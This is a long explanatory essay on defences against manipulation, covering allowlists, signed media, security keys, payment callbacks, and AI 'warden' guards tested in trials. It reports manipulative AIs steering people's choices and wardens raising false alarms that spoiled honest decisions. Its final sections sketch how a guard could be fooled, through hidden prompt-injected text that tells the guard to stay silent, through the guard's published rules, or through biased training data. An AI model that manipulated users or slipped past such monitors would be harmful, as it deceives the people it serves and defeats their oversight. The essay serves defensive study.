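One response is to wait for more evidence before acting on an alarm, as *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes. Suppose that 1% of senders are manipulators, that everything they send is manipulative, and that the detector's mistakes are independent. A sender whose first message is flagged has a 16% chance of being a manipulator. The chance rises to 78% if the second message is also flagged, and to almost 99% if the third is too. In practice the mistakes wouldn't be independent, because an honest campaigner who writes emotionally might be flagged every time. A manipulator could also do damage while the defender waits.

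Combining the two policies helps more. Suppose 900 of the 1,000 messages come from approved senders and are harmless, and the detector checks only the other 100, which include all ten manipulative ones. It now raises about 14 alarms, of which 68% are correct. The improvement depends on the approved senders being as honest as assumed.

### Approved lists for calls and reading

A telephone can use this combination because it can compare each caller's number with a list. In Britain, local consumer protection offices, known as Trading Standards, install a device called trueCall in the homes of older and vulnerable people. According to the Chartered Trading Standards Institute's *trueCall* page, the device lets trusted callers straight through, blocks known nuisance callers, and checks everyone else before the phone rings.

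South Ayrshire Trading Standards (2023) reported that 34% of calls to the 174 homes it had equipped with call blockers were nuisance or scam calls. At that rate, even the imperfect detector in the table would be right about nine times in ten. The office also reported that the devices blocked 99% of the unwanted calls. National Trading Standards' *Impact of call blockers on user well being* (2020) gives the same percentage for a different group of homes and cites the device's manufacturer as the source.

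National Trading Standards' *Successful project blocks over 100,000 nuisance calls* reports that, after a project with more than 1,500 of these devices, three-quarters of the participants surveyed said they no longer felt at risk from telephone scams. Feeling safe matters to people who had been afraid to answer the phone, but it doesn't measure how much money they lost.

Nation.Cymru describes a case in Wales where detection wasn't enough. A woman found her 85-year-old aunt searching for her bank card while a scammer waited on the phone. Trading Standards installed a trueCall device, but some callers got past its filter, so staff set it to accept only callers on a trusted list. The niece said this worked brilliantly.

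A strict list of approved callers suits someone who hears mostly from a few relatives and a doctor. It is a worse choice for someone waiting to hear from an employer or a hospital, because the call may come from a number that isn't on the list. 9to5Mac explains that iPhones now offer a compromise between letting all unknown callers ring and silencing them all, which is to have the phone first ask why they are calling. A scammer can lie in reply, and an AI can do so on thousands of calls at once, but the owner at least gets time to think before speaking to anyone.

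Parents can make a similar choice about what their children watch. YouTube Kids normally uses filters to select videos, but it also has a mode in which a child can watch only what a parent has approved and cannot search. This is practical for a small child who is happy with twenty programs. It becomes less practical as the child grows older and wants to look things up, and the parent can no longer check everything first.

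Someone who puts a newspaper on a list of approved sources is approving stories that nobody has written yet, because the paper publishes new ones every day. An administrator does much the same by approving everything a software publisher signs. Approving a single program by its hash is different, because that program stays the same until someone updates it.

### Proof of origin for pictures and video

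Readers who rely on a source also need to know that a picture really came from it. C2PA, a standard from a coalition of technology and media companies, lets a camera or editing program attach a signed record to a file. The record can include when and how someone made the file and what they changed. The camera or program calculates a hash of the contents and signs it with a secret key. A viewer's software checks the signature, and the check fails if anyone has since altered the picture.

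A valid signature shows where a file came from, but not whether its content is true. A photographer can stage a scene or take a signed photograph of a fake displayed on a screen. An old picture of a flood keeps its valid signature when someone posts it under a false caption. If Internet Wire had signed its press releases in 2000, the Emulex hoax would have carried a genuine Internet Wire signature.

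A missing signature shows even less. Most honest pictures don't have one, and taking a screenshot of a signed picture removes the signature. A reader who refused all unsigned pictures would reject most of the real ones, including those taken by witnesses with ordinary phones. Email providers had the same problem until large senders adopted authentication. Signed records are more useful to a newsroom verifying a picture from its own photographer, because the newsroom knows the picture should have a signature.

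### Whether to block bad sources or build trust in good ones

An allowlist keeps out bad sources and gives people a reason to believe good ones. Acerbi, Altay and Mercier (2022), in *Fighting misinformation or fighting for information?*, argue that more effort should go into getting people to believe reliable sources. They start from estimates that only about 5% of the news people see online in the United States and Europe comes from unreliable sources. In experiments, people accept about 60% of true news and 30% of fake news. They score the health of public information as the amount of reliable news people accept minus the amount of misinformation they accept.

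Out of 1,000 news items, people would accept 570 of the 950 reliable ones and 15 of the 50 unreliable ones. Subtracting the second number from the first gives a score of 555. If people accepted no unreliable items, the score would rise by only 15. Each percentage point increase in acceptance of reliable items would add 9.5.

Acerbi and colleagues report that one extra point of trust does as much good as eliminating belief in misinformation. Based on the paper's own numbers, it would take about 1.6 points. One point is enough only if misinformation makes up no more than about 3% of the news. This weakens the claim slightly, but the argument still holds, since gaining two points still sounds far more achievable than ending all belief in misinformation.

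By the same arithmetic, a strict list can do more harm than good. A list that blocked all the misinformation would add 15 points to the score, but if it also blocked more than about 2.6% of the reliable news, the loss would outweigh the gain. A list that left out small local papers, new publications and most foreign ones could easily block more than that.

The score treats every item as equally important, so accepting a true football result makes up for accepting a false cancer cure. The paper acknowledges this but argues that an especially harmful falsehood can be countered by an equally valuable truth. That helps only if the truth reaches the same people in time. *A focus shift in the evaluation of misinformation interventions* (Tay, Lewandowsky and colleagues, 2023) cites research linking misinformation to harm, including to people's health. Mercier disagrees with van der Linden, who helped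 develop inoculation, about how common and harmful misinformation is (*Is the Misinformation Crisis Overblown?*, Undark, 2024).

The 5% estimate also covers only news sources. It leaves out group chats, memes and private conversations with an AI, so it is weak evidence of how often people encounter the kind of manipulation that worried Steinhardt.

Trust is also hard to raise. Acerbi and colleagues cite research on labels that tell readers how reliable a news source is. The labels improved the news diets of the 10% of people whose diets were worst, but overall their effects were inconsistent and often absent. Boxes explaining who reported a story and how they reported it did make the story seem more credible, but a dishonest publisher could add such a box too.

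### Who keeps the list

Android shows how much power a list of approved sources can give the company that keeps it. On 30 September 2026, Google began requiring apps from participating stores in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand to come from developers who have registered with it. Help Net Security's *Android developer verification will reach every install source* (2026) reports that the rule will start to spread to every country in January 2027, and then to every source of apps. The Hacker News' *Google Sets Sept. 30 Deadline for Android Developer Verification in Four Countries* (2026) cites an estimate that the phones the rule applies to make up more than 95% of Android devices outside China.

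Google has a serious reason to make developers register. TecnoAndroid's *Verifica sviluppatori Android* (2026) repeats the company's figure that sources outside its own store carried more than 90 times as much malware as the store did. Registration doesn't prove that an app is safe, but it stops a developer caught distributing malware from simply returning under another name.

Keep Android Open, a campaign against the rule, objects that it lets one company decide which software people may trust. The campaign overstates its case when it calls the change an irrevocable block, because experienced users can still install unregistered apps by a slower route, but its worry about who decides is reasonable. Developers who don't show government identification can share an app with at most 50 devices, which is enough for a student project but far too few for an anonymous programmer who wants to help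 protesters.

A list of approved news sources would raise the same worry in a stronger form, because governments and companies have opinions about the news. In 2011, junk messages buried a hashtag used by Russian activists, but the activists could still post. If only approved accounts had been able to reach the public, the authorities could have silenced the activists by denying them approval, without using junk messages.

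Even someone who chooses approved sources honestly will tend to pick established ones, because they have a record to judge. New ideas often come from people without one. A reader who follows only approved sources will hear such an idea only after one of those sources takes it up, and may never hear it if all of them are wrong in the same way.

Attackers also have reason to take over an approved source, as the XZ backdoor showed. Even without an attack, an approved source can pass on errors. In May 2025 the *Chicago Sun-Times* printed a summer reading list, supplied by another company, in which most of the books did not exist. A freelance writer had used AI to compile it and hadn't checked the result. Readers who trusted the newspaper had less reason to check the list than if a stranger had sent it to them.

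### The closed circle

If AI persuasion becomes powerful enough, the only safe allowlist may be a small circle of trusted friends and AIs, with everyone else blocked. Christiano worried about what people would lose by cutting off everyone else, but doing so might also protect them less than he supposed.

A trusted circle is vulnerable because its members know people outside it. Cohen (1984) found a similar problem with computer viruses and concluded that the only practical way to protect computers that share programs was to limit both the sharing and how far information could pass from one user to the next. If each person trusts ten others and none of their contacts overlap, a claim can come from any of a thousand people three steps away. The friend who passes it on may sincerely believe it, so checking who sent the message would reveal nothing wrong.

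A circle could try to catch this by watching for unexpected changes in members' opinions, but people also change their minds when they learn something. If their friends' AIs treated every surprising opinion as a sign of manipulation, members would learn to express only predictable opinions. The circle would then no longer be able to correct its own mistakes, including any mistake about whom to trust.

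People already take a less drastic approach, ignoring most messages from strangers but not all. Strangers could also leave a deposit with each message and lose it if the recipient judged the message harmful. A deposit of one cent per message would have put almost $3.5 million at risk in the Storm pharmacy campaign, which would have brought in less than $3,000. But that deposit would hardly deter an AI persuader that needs only a few long conversations, and one large enough to do so would also keep out honest people with little money.

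### Strict rules for a few decisions

Default deny is much easier to accept when it limits what people do instead of what they read. Nobody can list every source that might teach them something, but most people could name the two or three they would want to consult before moving their savings or refusing a treatment. Like Ranum's 30 programs, that list is short enough to keep. People who use it can still read anything and talk to anyone, as long as they never act solely on a message from outside the list.

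This also avoids the base-rate problem. A person who makes five such decisions a year can check all of them, so nobody has to detect which ones a manipulator has influenced. Exceptions are still possible if they are slow. Google's *Android developer verification* (2026) describes a process for installing unregistered apps, with security checkpoints meant to resist scammers who pressure victims to complete it.

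The rule depends on someone recognizing that a decision is important before they make it. People can usually do this with a bank transfer, but not with an opinion that changes gradually.

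## Setting procedures that block whole classes of manipulation

Software engineers can sometimes build programs so that a whole class of flaws is impossible, instead of finding and patching each one. Some procedures protect human decisions, such as whether to make a payment, in a similar way.

### Removing a class of flaws from software

One such class is SQL injection. SQL is a language that programs use to query databases. Suppose a website looks up a customer by pasting whatever the visitor types into this command, in place of the dots:

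`SELECT * FROM customers WHERE name = '...'`

A visitor who types `x' OR '1'='1` closes the quotation mark early and adds a condition that is always true, so the database returns every customer. Developers can try to remove dangerous characters from what visitors type, but US government agencies warn that attackers can often get around this, according to Industrial Cyber's *CISA, FBI release secure by design alert*.

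The agencies recommend parameterized queries, in which the program sends the database a command with an empty slot for the name and supplies the name separately. The database then treats anything in the slot as a name, so the malicious text the visitor typed matches no customer. The developer doesn't need to predict what attackers will type.

This works only where developers use it. CISA (2024), the US cybersecurity agency, noted that companies were still selling software with SQL injection flaws two decades after the problem and its remedies became widely known. One such flaw, in MOVEit, led to many breaches in 2023.

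The curl flaw belonged to a different class, memory-safety flaws, in which a program reads or writes outside the block of memory it should be using. In the C language, programmers must prevent this themselves. A memory-safe language such as Rust rejects most code that could do it, or stops the program before it does any damage.

Google has been writing more of Android's new code in Rust. Vander Stoep (2025), in *Rust in Android*, reports that memory-safety flaws fell from more than 70% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to below 20% in 2025. Google had found one such flaw in about 5 million lines of Rust, and fixed it before release. Rust's rate was therefore 0.2 flaws per million lines, compared with about 1,000 per million in Android's C and C++ code. People have had longer to find flaws in the older code, but this could hardly explain so large a difference.

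Rust doesn't remove the class completely. About 4% of Android's Rust code is in sections where programmers can bypass some of the checks, and the one flaw came from such code. A separate protection in Android's memory system would have kept attackers from exploiting it.

The safer language also saved time. Rust changes spent about 25% less time in review than C++ changes, and engineers had to undo medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often. People tend to avoid safeguards that slow them down, so speed also matters for procedures that block manipulation.

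### How a security key defeats a fake login page

The equivalent principle for people is that the outcome shouldn't depend on whether they notice the deception. NIST, the US standards agency, counts a login method as phishing-resistant only if it keeps credentials from an impostor "without relying on the vigilance of the claimant", meaning the person logging in.

Hardware security keys, small devices that people plug into a computer, meet this standard. In *Security Keys*, Lang, Czeskis and colleagues describe the design Google helped develop. They assumed that most users would fall for a skilled imitation of their bank's website.

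When a customer registers a security key at bank.com, the key creates a private number and a matching public one, and ties them to that address. The bank stores the public number. At each login, the bank sends a random challenge, the customer touches the key, and the key signs the challenge with the private number. The bank checks the signature with the public number.

Now suppose the customer is fooled by a perfect copy of the site at bamk.com:

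1. The customer types the password, and the attacker immediately enters it at the real bank.
2. The bank sends a challenge, which the attacker forwards to the customer's browser.
3. The browser gives the key the challenge, along with the address it is really connected to, bamk.com.
4. The key finds that the requested credential belongs to bank.com and rejects the request, so the attacker has no signature to send to the bank.

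A customer who is completely convinced by the fake page can touch the key ten times without changing this result. If the attacker has the key create a new credential for bamk.com, the bank won't recognize its signature. A one-time code doesn't give this protection, because the customer can type it into the fake page and the attacker can pass it to the bank before it expires.

A passkey is the same kind of credential, usually stored on a phone or computer. Under the current web standard, W3C's *Web Authentication* (2026), the browser and the device together ensure that only a site's own addresses can use its passkeys. A site can also let one passkey work at several related addresses, PPC Land reports. Its owner then has to keep attackers from gaining control of any of them.

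Google began requiring security keys for all its employees in early 2017. In July 2018 it told KrebsOnSecurity (2018) that there had been "no reported or confirmed account takeovers" since then among its more than 85,000 employees. None of the workplace training trials came close to this result. But Google was reporting on itself, gave no earlier rate for comparison, and could count only the takeovers it knew about. Employees may still have given away their passwords, as Brian Krebs, who wrote the article, pointed out to a reader, but the keys are meant to protect the account even when an employee makes that mistake.

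The keys were also easier to use. In an earlier study of Google's employees, Lang and colleagues found that 3% of logins with one-time codes failed, while none with security keys did. Logging in was faster with the keys, and Google's support staff estimated that switching to them saved thousands of hours of support work a year.

A security key checks where a login request comes from, but not whether the user's next action is a mistake. It has no screen to show the user what they are approving, so malicious software on the computer could still change the amount of a transfer. It also could not have protected Arup, because the employee was allowed to make payments.

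### The call that would have saved Arup

In mid-January 2024, an employee in Arup's Hong Kong office received a message, apparently from the company's chief financial officer in Britain, about a secret transaction. Fortune (2024) reports that he was suspicious until a video call reassured him. According to The Standard, he recalled that four to six staff were due to attend, and that the "CFO" spent most of the call giving payment instructions and ended it in a hurry. Hong Kong Free Press (2024) reports that, according to police, everyone else he saw on the call was fake.

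Police believed that the scammers had recorded the deepfake call in advance, using public videos of the executive, though people often describe it as live. According to the Hong Kong government's *Combating frauds involving deepfake*, the employee never really interacted with anyone in the meeting, and the scammers sent further instructions by instant message. He made 15 transfers to five bank accounts over about a week and discovered the fraud when he checked with head office.

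The same check before the first transfer would have saved all 25.6 million dollars. In a callback, the employee ends the conversation and dials a number the company recorded before the request arrived. A scammer could pass this check only by controlling the real finance chief's phone or changing the company's records beforehand. A callback works for the same reason as a security key, which relies on an address recorded at registration instead of how a page looks. The table shows how this and other measures would probably have worked at Arup.

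| Measure | Likely result |
|---|---|
| Requiring a security key to log in | No effect, because the employee was authorized to pay |
| Asking the "CFO" to turn his head | Would probably have exposed a recording, but perhaps not a good live deepfake |
| Calling the CFO on a known number before paying | Would have stopped the first transfer |
| Adding a second approver who joins the video call | Could have failed, because both approvers would have seen the same fakes |
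| Adding a second approver who calls the CFO separately | Would have stopped the first transfer |
| Holding payments to new accounts for three days | Would have saved part of the money |

Hong Kong police recommend both the head-turning test and the phone call. The test will become less useful as deepfakes improve, because it depends on an employee spotting a flaw in the video, but the call works however good the video is. In May 2024 an employee of another company in Hong Kong sent nearly HK$4 million (about $500,000) after a half-hour video meeting with a fake finance chief. The same call would have stopped that fraud too.

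The evidence for callbacks comes from cases like these, not from controlled trials. The benefit could be large, since the FBI's complaint center, IC3, recorded $3 billion in losses from business email compromise in 2025. Individuals can use the same procedure. According to iDrop News' *FBI Says Cybercrime Cost Americans a Record $21 Billion in 2025*, the FBI advises anyone called by their bank's "fraud team" to hang up and dial the number on their card.

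### Second approvals and delays

With two-person approval, a payment goes through only if two people agree to it. If *p* is the chance that a scammer fools the first person, and *q* is the chance that the second then approves as well, the fraud succeeds with probability *p* × *q*. If *p* is 10% and the second approver checks independently and is just as easy to fool, *q* is also 10% and the fraud has a 1% chance of success. If both watched the same convincing video call and *q* is 80%, the chance is 8%. If the second approver signs whatever the first has signed, the chance stays at 10%.

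The second approver therefore needs a separate source of information. For example, one employee can prepare the payment, and another who hasn't spoken to the requester can make the callback.

A delay gives the victim, a colleague or the bank time to discover the fraud while the money can still be recovered, even if nobody doubts the request when it arrives. If Arup's transfers were spread evenly over a seven-day week and the employee called head office at the end, a three-day hold on each transfer would have saved about three-sevenths of the money, or $11 million.

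Since October 2024, British banks, which must reimburse many fraud victims, have been able to hold a suspicious payment for up to 72 hours longer than before. The hold is stronger than a right to cancel because it applies unless someone lifts it. American buyers, for example, can cancel many door-to-door sales within three business days, but this helps only those who realize their mistake in time.

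Delays work poorly against scammers who keep talking to their victims. Investment fraud cost victims $8.6 billion in 2025 by IC3's count, almost three times as much as business email compromise, and it often involves weeks or months of conversation. Someone who has trusted an online friend for months will probably still trust them when the delay ends. Delays also hold up honest payments, for example when a family has to complete a house purchase that day.

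Singapore went further in July 2025, when a new law let police order banks to restrict the account of someone they believe is about to pay a scammer. The order lasts up to 30 days at first and can apply even if the account holder objects. This may protect a pensioner's savings, but it takes away her control over them. A person could avoid this conflict by choosing in advance to have payments delayed, much as some gamblers ask casinos to turn them away.

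### Protecting votes and verdicts

Before the secret ballot, a politician who paid for someone's vote could watch whether they cast it as agreed. In a private booth, a voter can take the money and vote for someone else without the buyer knowing. Bought votes therefore lose most of their value, and officials don't have to find out who took bribes. The same secrecy protects a tenant whose landlord threatens eviction over how they vote.

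Gary Cox and Morgan Kousser studied newspaper reports from rural New York before and after the state introduced the secret ballot in 1890. Reports of parties paying people to vote for them became less common, while reports of parties paying opponents' supporters to stay home became more common. The secret ballot hid how people voted but not whether they voted, so parties turned to paying for abstention, which they could still check.

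The secret ballot's protection also weakens if a voter can photograph a marked ballot or fills in a postal ballot while a buyer watches. It blocks bribes and threats but not deception, because a voter misled by an AI will sincerely vote as the AI's owner wanted, even in secret.

Courts come closer to protecting beliefs while people are still forming them. A judge generally may not discuss a case privately with one side, so each side can hear what the other says and reply. Jurors may not discuss the case with outsiders. In *Remmer v. United States* (1954), someone had suggested to a juror that he could profit from a verdict favoring the defendant. The US Supreme Court held that courts should presume such private contact harmful unless the government shows otherwise.

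Under these contact rules, a judge doesn't have to recognize a misleading argument alone, because the opposing lawyer has the chance and a strong reason to expose it. It is hard to measure how many wrong verdicts the rules prevent. The rules also depend on someone discovering forbidden contact. A juror who asks an AI assistant about the case at home may get a one-sided account that neither lawyer can answer, and the court may never learn of it.

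People accept these restrictions because a trial concerns one question and eventually ends, but they would not tolerate the same restrictions on every subject they might form an opinion about.

### How procedures fail

Most frauds give the victim a reason to skip the check. The Arup scammers said the transaction was secret, which discouraged the employee from asking colleagues about it. A callback rule that exempts urgent requests from senior executives would leave out the requests that scammers imitate. A company can instead name a deputy for employees to call when the finance chief can't be reached. Executives also have to welcome these calls, because an employee scolded for checking may not check again.

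Attackers can also get around a procedure by changing the record it relies on. For example, an impostor can tell the help desk that they have lost their security key. Krebs described a Google service for people at high risk that may make users who lose their keys wait several days to regain access, which gives the real owner time to notice a false claim. Honest users are less likely to have to wait if they register a spare key in advance.

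Callbacks have the same weakness. If a scammer persuades a clerk in March to update a supplier's phone number, the callback in April will reach the scammer. A company should therefore confirm a new number by calling the old one.

Approvers also stop paying attention when almost every request they see is honest. Inattention is harmless with a security key, because the key checks the website's address even if its owner touches it without thinking. Two-person approval, however, depends on the approver's attention. Callbacks depend on attention less, because an employee who makes them out of habit still reaches the real finance chief.

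One remedy is to require a second approval only for large payments. Arup's transfers averaged $1.7 million, so a limit of $1 million would have caught at least some of them. But scammers who knew the limit could split the money into smaller amounts. Applying the limit to the total sent to each new account would make this harder, since the five accounts received an average of more than $5 million.

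### When there is no single decision to guard

When a belief changes gradually, there is no known point for a procedure to protect. Suppose a voter rates a party at 70 out of 100, and an AI assistant lowers her rating by one point a week. She would hardly notice the change in any one week, but after a year her rating would be 18.

A scheduled review could create the missing point. She would write down her view, her reasons and what would change her mind, then compare her current view with this record every three months. At the first review she would see a drop of 13 points. She could then ask what caused it and discuss it with someone, chosen in advance, who doesn't use the same assistant.

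The record has to be in writing, because people remember their old opinions poorly. In a 1973 experiment by George Goethals and Richard Reckman, high school students gave their views on busing pupils to integrate schools, and later discussed the subject with a persuasive student working for the researchers. The students' views shifted, and they tended to remember their original views as closer to the new ones than they really were.

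A review shows that a belief has changed, but not whether manipulation changed it. For example, the party might have spent the year breaking its promises. People might also cling to an old view because they once wrote it down, or let the assistant that changed their mind help them explain why. Scheduled reviews are a plausible defense against manipulation by AI, but they haven't been tested for this.

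Reviews may be more useful for lasting commitments, such as a monthly donation, a will or the standing instructions someone gives an AI that acts for them. Christiano worried that an opponent could change what a person wants and leave a loyal AI to carry out the new wish. Even if the wish changes gradually, the person has to change the AI's instructions at a particular moment. The AI could delay any major change for a month and then ask the person to confirm it. This would stop a change made under brief pressure, but not one the person still wants a month later.

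## Using an AI assistant as a guard

Procedures do little in the ordinary conversations where beliefs gradually change. A guardian assistant is an AI system that monitors what reaches a person and warns of or blocks manipulation. It could cover these conversations too, and could read every message in a year of chats, which no friend would do. But the person would be relying on one AI for protection from another, and would need some reason to trust the guardian.

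### Three conditions for a guard

Engineers faced a similar problem when people began to share large computers. The US Air Force wanted staff with different security clearances to use the same machine. A barrier around the machine was no protection against a hostile user who had a valid account. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, proposed a reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what its user may do. It had to meet three conditions:

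- It checks every request, with no way around it.
- Nobody can tamper with it.
- It is small enough for people to analyze and test completely.

Anderson noted that programs that skip the checks become part of the security apparatus and have to meet the same standards. Engineers now call that apparatus the trusted computing base, meaning the parts of a system that must work correctly for it to be secure. Anything outside it can fail, or even be hostile, without breaking security, so designers try to keep the base small.

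Honeywell's operating system GCOS III failed all three conditions. The hardware kept each user's program inside its own area of memory, but most of the operating system ran without this check, even when reading and writing data for the program. The operating system was therefore part of the trusted computing base, and its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were too many to verify. Testers had broken into it several times.

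A guardian assistant does badly on the same conditions. If it runs in a browser, it misses phone calls, television and conversations at dinner. If its user exempts her brother's messages because she trusts him, he joins her trusted computing base, and a manipulator who convinces him can get a claim past the guard. The guard also has to read what the manipulator writes, which gives the manipulator a way to tamper with it. Finally, the guard is far too large to verify. One that researchers have tested has about 70 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and nobody can check them line by line as a programmer checks code.

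A reference monitor's task is also easier, because it only checks whether a request is on the list. No such list exists for influence, so a guardian assistant has to judge each message and will sometimes be wrong. It can't be proved secure in the way Anderson wanted, but it could still help most people most of the time. Two trials have measured how much it helps.

### The warden trial

In Wachowiak and colleagues' experiment on personalized manipulation, 120 participants discussed their decisions with an AI, and some of them had a guard, called a warden. After each of the AI's messages, the warden could send the participant a private note, but it couldn't block anything. The manipulative AI was Gemini 3 Flash, and the warden was the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash.

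The manipulative AI got the decision it wanted 65.4% of the time without a warden and 30.4% of the time with one. The warden cut its success rate by 45 percentage points in an investment decision, 39 in a request for access to files, 38 in the choice of a business pitch and 19 in a hiring decision, though the hiring result could be due to chance.

The file request was fairly easy to judge because the AI requested access to the user's entire home directory to build a simple website. The hiring advice was harder to judge because the manipulative AI argued for the weaker of two candidates, and an honest consultant would also discuss each candidate's strengths.

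When the AI was honest, however, participants with a warden made the right decision 8.6 points less often. In one hiring conversation, the AI raised honest doubts about a candidate, and the warden described this as an attempt to undermine the participant's choice. In the investment decision, the warden treated sound advice about the best average return as possible manipulation and reinforced some participants' wish to avoid the worst outcome.

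Some of these lost points may not have been real losses. Many participants who refused an honest request for access to a folder offered to upload the necessary file instead, which was arguably the better choice. In the business pitch, participants did better with the warden even when the AI was honest.

The trial doesn't show which part of the warden helped. Participants may have become more careful because something was watching for manipulation, and the trial didn't test this by giving another group a warden with useless advice. In simulations with AI models in place of participants, the manipulator's success rate was 23 percentage points lower when the warden explained its concerns than when it only announced a risk. But the simulated participants followed the warden's advice more closely than people did.

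The simulations also suggest that a warden doesn't have to be as capable as the manipulator to help. Across seven families of models, manipulators succeeded in 34.7% of conversations without a warden. The rate fell to 13.5% with a warden no more capable than the target, and to 10.8% with one as capable as the manipulator. This may be because noticing a pushy argument is easier than persuading someone with one.

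### The AI Watchdog trial

In *AI Watchdog* (2026), Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues put an animated dog beside a chat window. The dog barked when a separate AI model detected one of five kinds of manipulation: flattery, favoring a brand, claiming human feelings or memories, slipping in a topic the user hadn't raised, and making harmful suggestions. The 150 participants used an AI assistant to plan a week in Paris and research a work presentation. At ten points the assistant tried one of these kinds of manipulation, and the participant then made a choice.

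The researchers randomly divided participants into five groups of 30.

| Help that participants received | How often they followed the AI's steering |
|---|---|
| None | 71.7% |
| A lesson on the five methods beforehand | 60.0% |
| The same lesson, plus writing a manipulative message themselves | 59.3% |
| An immediate warning that they could dismiss | 53.7% |
| An immediate warning that required a written reply | 63.0% |

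Only the dismissable warning had a statistically significant effect. In one choice, half of the participants without help picked the hotel the AI favored, although it was rated lower and cost more than the alternative. Among those with dismissable warnings, 13% did.

The researchers had expected the required reply to work best, because making people stop and think had reduced overreliance on AI in earlier experiments with single decisions. They suggest that writing replies may have used up attention that participants needed for the conversation, but they didn't measure attention. The lessons, a form of prebunking, may have had a benefit of about 12 points, but groups of 30 were too small to confirm it. The advantage of dismissable warnings over the other kinds of help could also be due to chance.

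Participants could flag any message they thought was manipulative, but 80% never flagged a manipulative one. The dismissible warnings changed people's choices without making them flag more messages or report more manipulation afterward. Such warnings protect people while the guard is running, but these results give little reason to think people learned to protect themselves.

Unlike the warden trial, this one had no honest assistant for comparison, so the researchers couldn't measure the harm from false alarms. Participants in the dismissable group received an average of about 13 warnings each, about a third of them for messages the researchers had not scripted as manipulative. Following the AI wasn't always a mistake, since it might make a good suggestion after a compliment, for example, but someone who rejected everything it suggested would have had a perfect score.

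### When a warden does more good than harm

The warden trial measured both benefit and harm, so it can be used to estimate how common manipulation has to be before a warden is worth having. In each manipulative conversation, the warden lowers the chance of a manipulated decision by 35.0 points. In each honest conversation, it lowers the chance of a good decision by 8.6 points. If a manipulated decision is *k* times as bad as a good decision that the warden spoils, the warden does more good than harm when the share of manipulative conversations, *m*, satisfies

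$$m > \frac{8.6}{8.6+35.0\,k}$$

The table gives this break-even share for three values of *k*. The last column uses the simulation results, where the warden's benefit was 22.3 points and its harm was 14.8.

| How much worse a manipulated decision is | Break-even share, trial with people | Break-even share, simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Equally bad | 20% | 40% |
| 10 times as bad | 2.4% | 6.2% |
| 100 times as bad | 0.25% | 0.7% |

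A warden can benefit a user on balance and still seem useless to them. Suppose that 24 of 1,000 conversations are manipulative and that a manipulated decision is ten times as bad as a good decision the warden spoils. The warden prevents about 8 manipulated decisions and spoils about 84 good ones, so its benefit and harm are about equal. With a few more manipulative conversations, it would do more good than harm, but the user would still see about ten mistakes for every success and might well turn it off.

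The break-even share also depends on the type of decision. The warden protected people less in hiring, where its false alarms were also especially harmful. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, manipulation would have to occur in at least 31% of hiring conversations to justify using the warden.

The estimates assume that people keep paying attention to the warnings. Half of the conversations in the trial were manipulative, so the warden had many chances to be right. Where manipulation is rare, most warnings are false, and people may start to ignore them. A warden therefore makes sense for decisions such as moving a pension, where being manipulated is very harmful, but not for choosing a restaurant.

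### Attacks on the guard

Neither trial tested an attack on the guard itself, so the 30.4% success rate in the warden trial is an estimate for a manipulator that ignores the warden. A manipulator that targets the warden may do better. Anderson warned against reading too much into tests even when skilled people try to break a system and fail, because they may miss flaws.

One method is prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in text that an AI is only supposed to examine. A scammer could add a line to an email, in white letters on a white background, telling the guard that the sender has passed a security check and that no warning is necessary. The recipient can't see the line, but the guard reads it with the rest of the email.

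Programmers can prevent SQL injection, a similar attack, by keeping commands separate from visitors' text. But a language model processes its owner's instructions and the suspicious email as one sequence of text. Developers can train it to ignore instructions in the email, but they have no equally reliable way to keep the two apart.

A manipulator can also get past a guard without hidden instructions. Wachowiak and colleagues published the warden's instructions, which tell it to stay silent if a request looks routine and reasonable, or if its concerns are speculative. These rules are meant to prevent false alarms, but a manipulator can also learn from them how to avoid a warning. Jia Tan's patient help with XZ Utils would have looked routine for a long time.

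If manipulators silence the warden in half of their conversations, its benefit halves. The break-even share then rises from 20% to 33% if both mistakes are equally bad, or from 2.4% to 4.7% if a manipulated decision is ten times as bad.

A manipulator who controls what the guard writes could do more damage. Participants rated their trust in the warden at 3.9 out of 5 on average. If a trusted guard wrote that a caller really was from the bank, its note could be more convincing than anything the caller said.

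Developers could reduce this risk by putting a small, ordinary program between the guard and the user that lets through only a few fixed alerts. People could verify that program completely, as Anderson required, and a manipulator could no longer use the guard to deliver arguments. But fixed alerts protected the simulated targets much less than full explanations did, so the safer design may be less helpful.

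### Checking who made the guard

A guard can also fail because its builder has a conflict of interest. A company that sells advertising in its chatbot and also provides the guard has a reason to make the guard less sensitive to brand favoritism. Poonsiriwong and colleagues therefore kept their guard separate from the chatbot. They also want independent auditors to check the guard, because software that comments on another AI's messages is itself "a second layer of persuasion".

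Auditors have to trust their own tools, and the programmer Ken Thompson showed in 1984 how this can go wrong. His lecture "Reflections on Trusting Trust" concerns compilers, which turn written code into runnable programs. The attack has three steps:

1. The attacker changes the compiler so that whenever it compiles the login program, it adds a secret password.
2. Anyone who read the compiler's code would notice this. The attacker therefore also makes the compiler add both changes whenever it compiles a new version of itself.
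3. The attacker compiles this version once, then deletes the changes from the code.

The code now looks clean, but every compiler built from it with the altered compiler still contains the backdoor. Anderson had already recommended that developers certify compilers as free of such "trap-doors" or check their output independently.

The same could happen to a guard if its maker uses one AI to write its training examples and another to test it. If the first AI favors the company's products, the guard may learn to treat that favoritism as normal. The testing AI may miss the bias if it shares it. An auditor who read the guard's instructions would find nothing wrong. A second guard assigned to watch the first would also need to be checked.

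Programmers have a partial solution to Thompson's problem. David A. Wheeler proposed compiling the suspect compiler's source code with an unrelated compiler, then using the result to compile the same source code again. Under the right conditions, the final program should match the suspect compiler exactly, and any difference is a reason to investigate. An attacker would have to corrupt both compilers to avoid detection.

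AI guards can't be compared so exactly, because two honest models often give different answers. But an unrelated guard can still catch errors that a related one would share. In the warden trial, the warden objected to much of the manipulation even though it and the manipulator both came from Google's Gemini family. This offers only limited reassurance about shared errors, because the manipulator's goal came from its instructions. The result doesn't show whether a warden would detect a bias that both models had acquired in training.

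### When people depend on the guard

People who get used to a guard may also stop checking messages for themselves and assume that any message it doesn't flag is safe. The AI Watchdog detector missed about one in eight of the scripted manipulations. Neither trial removed the guard afterward to test whether people had become worse at judging messages on their own.

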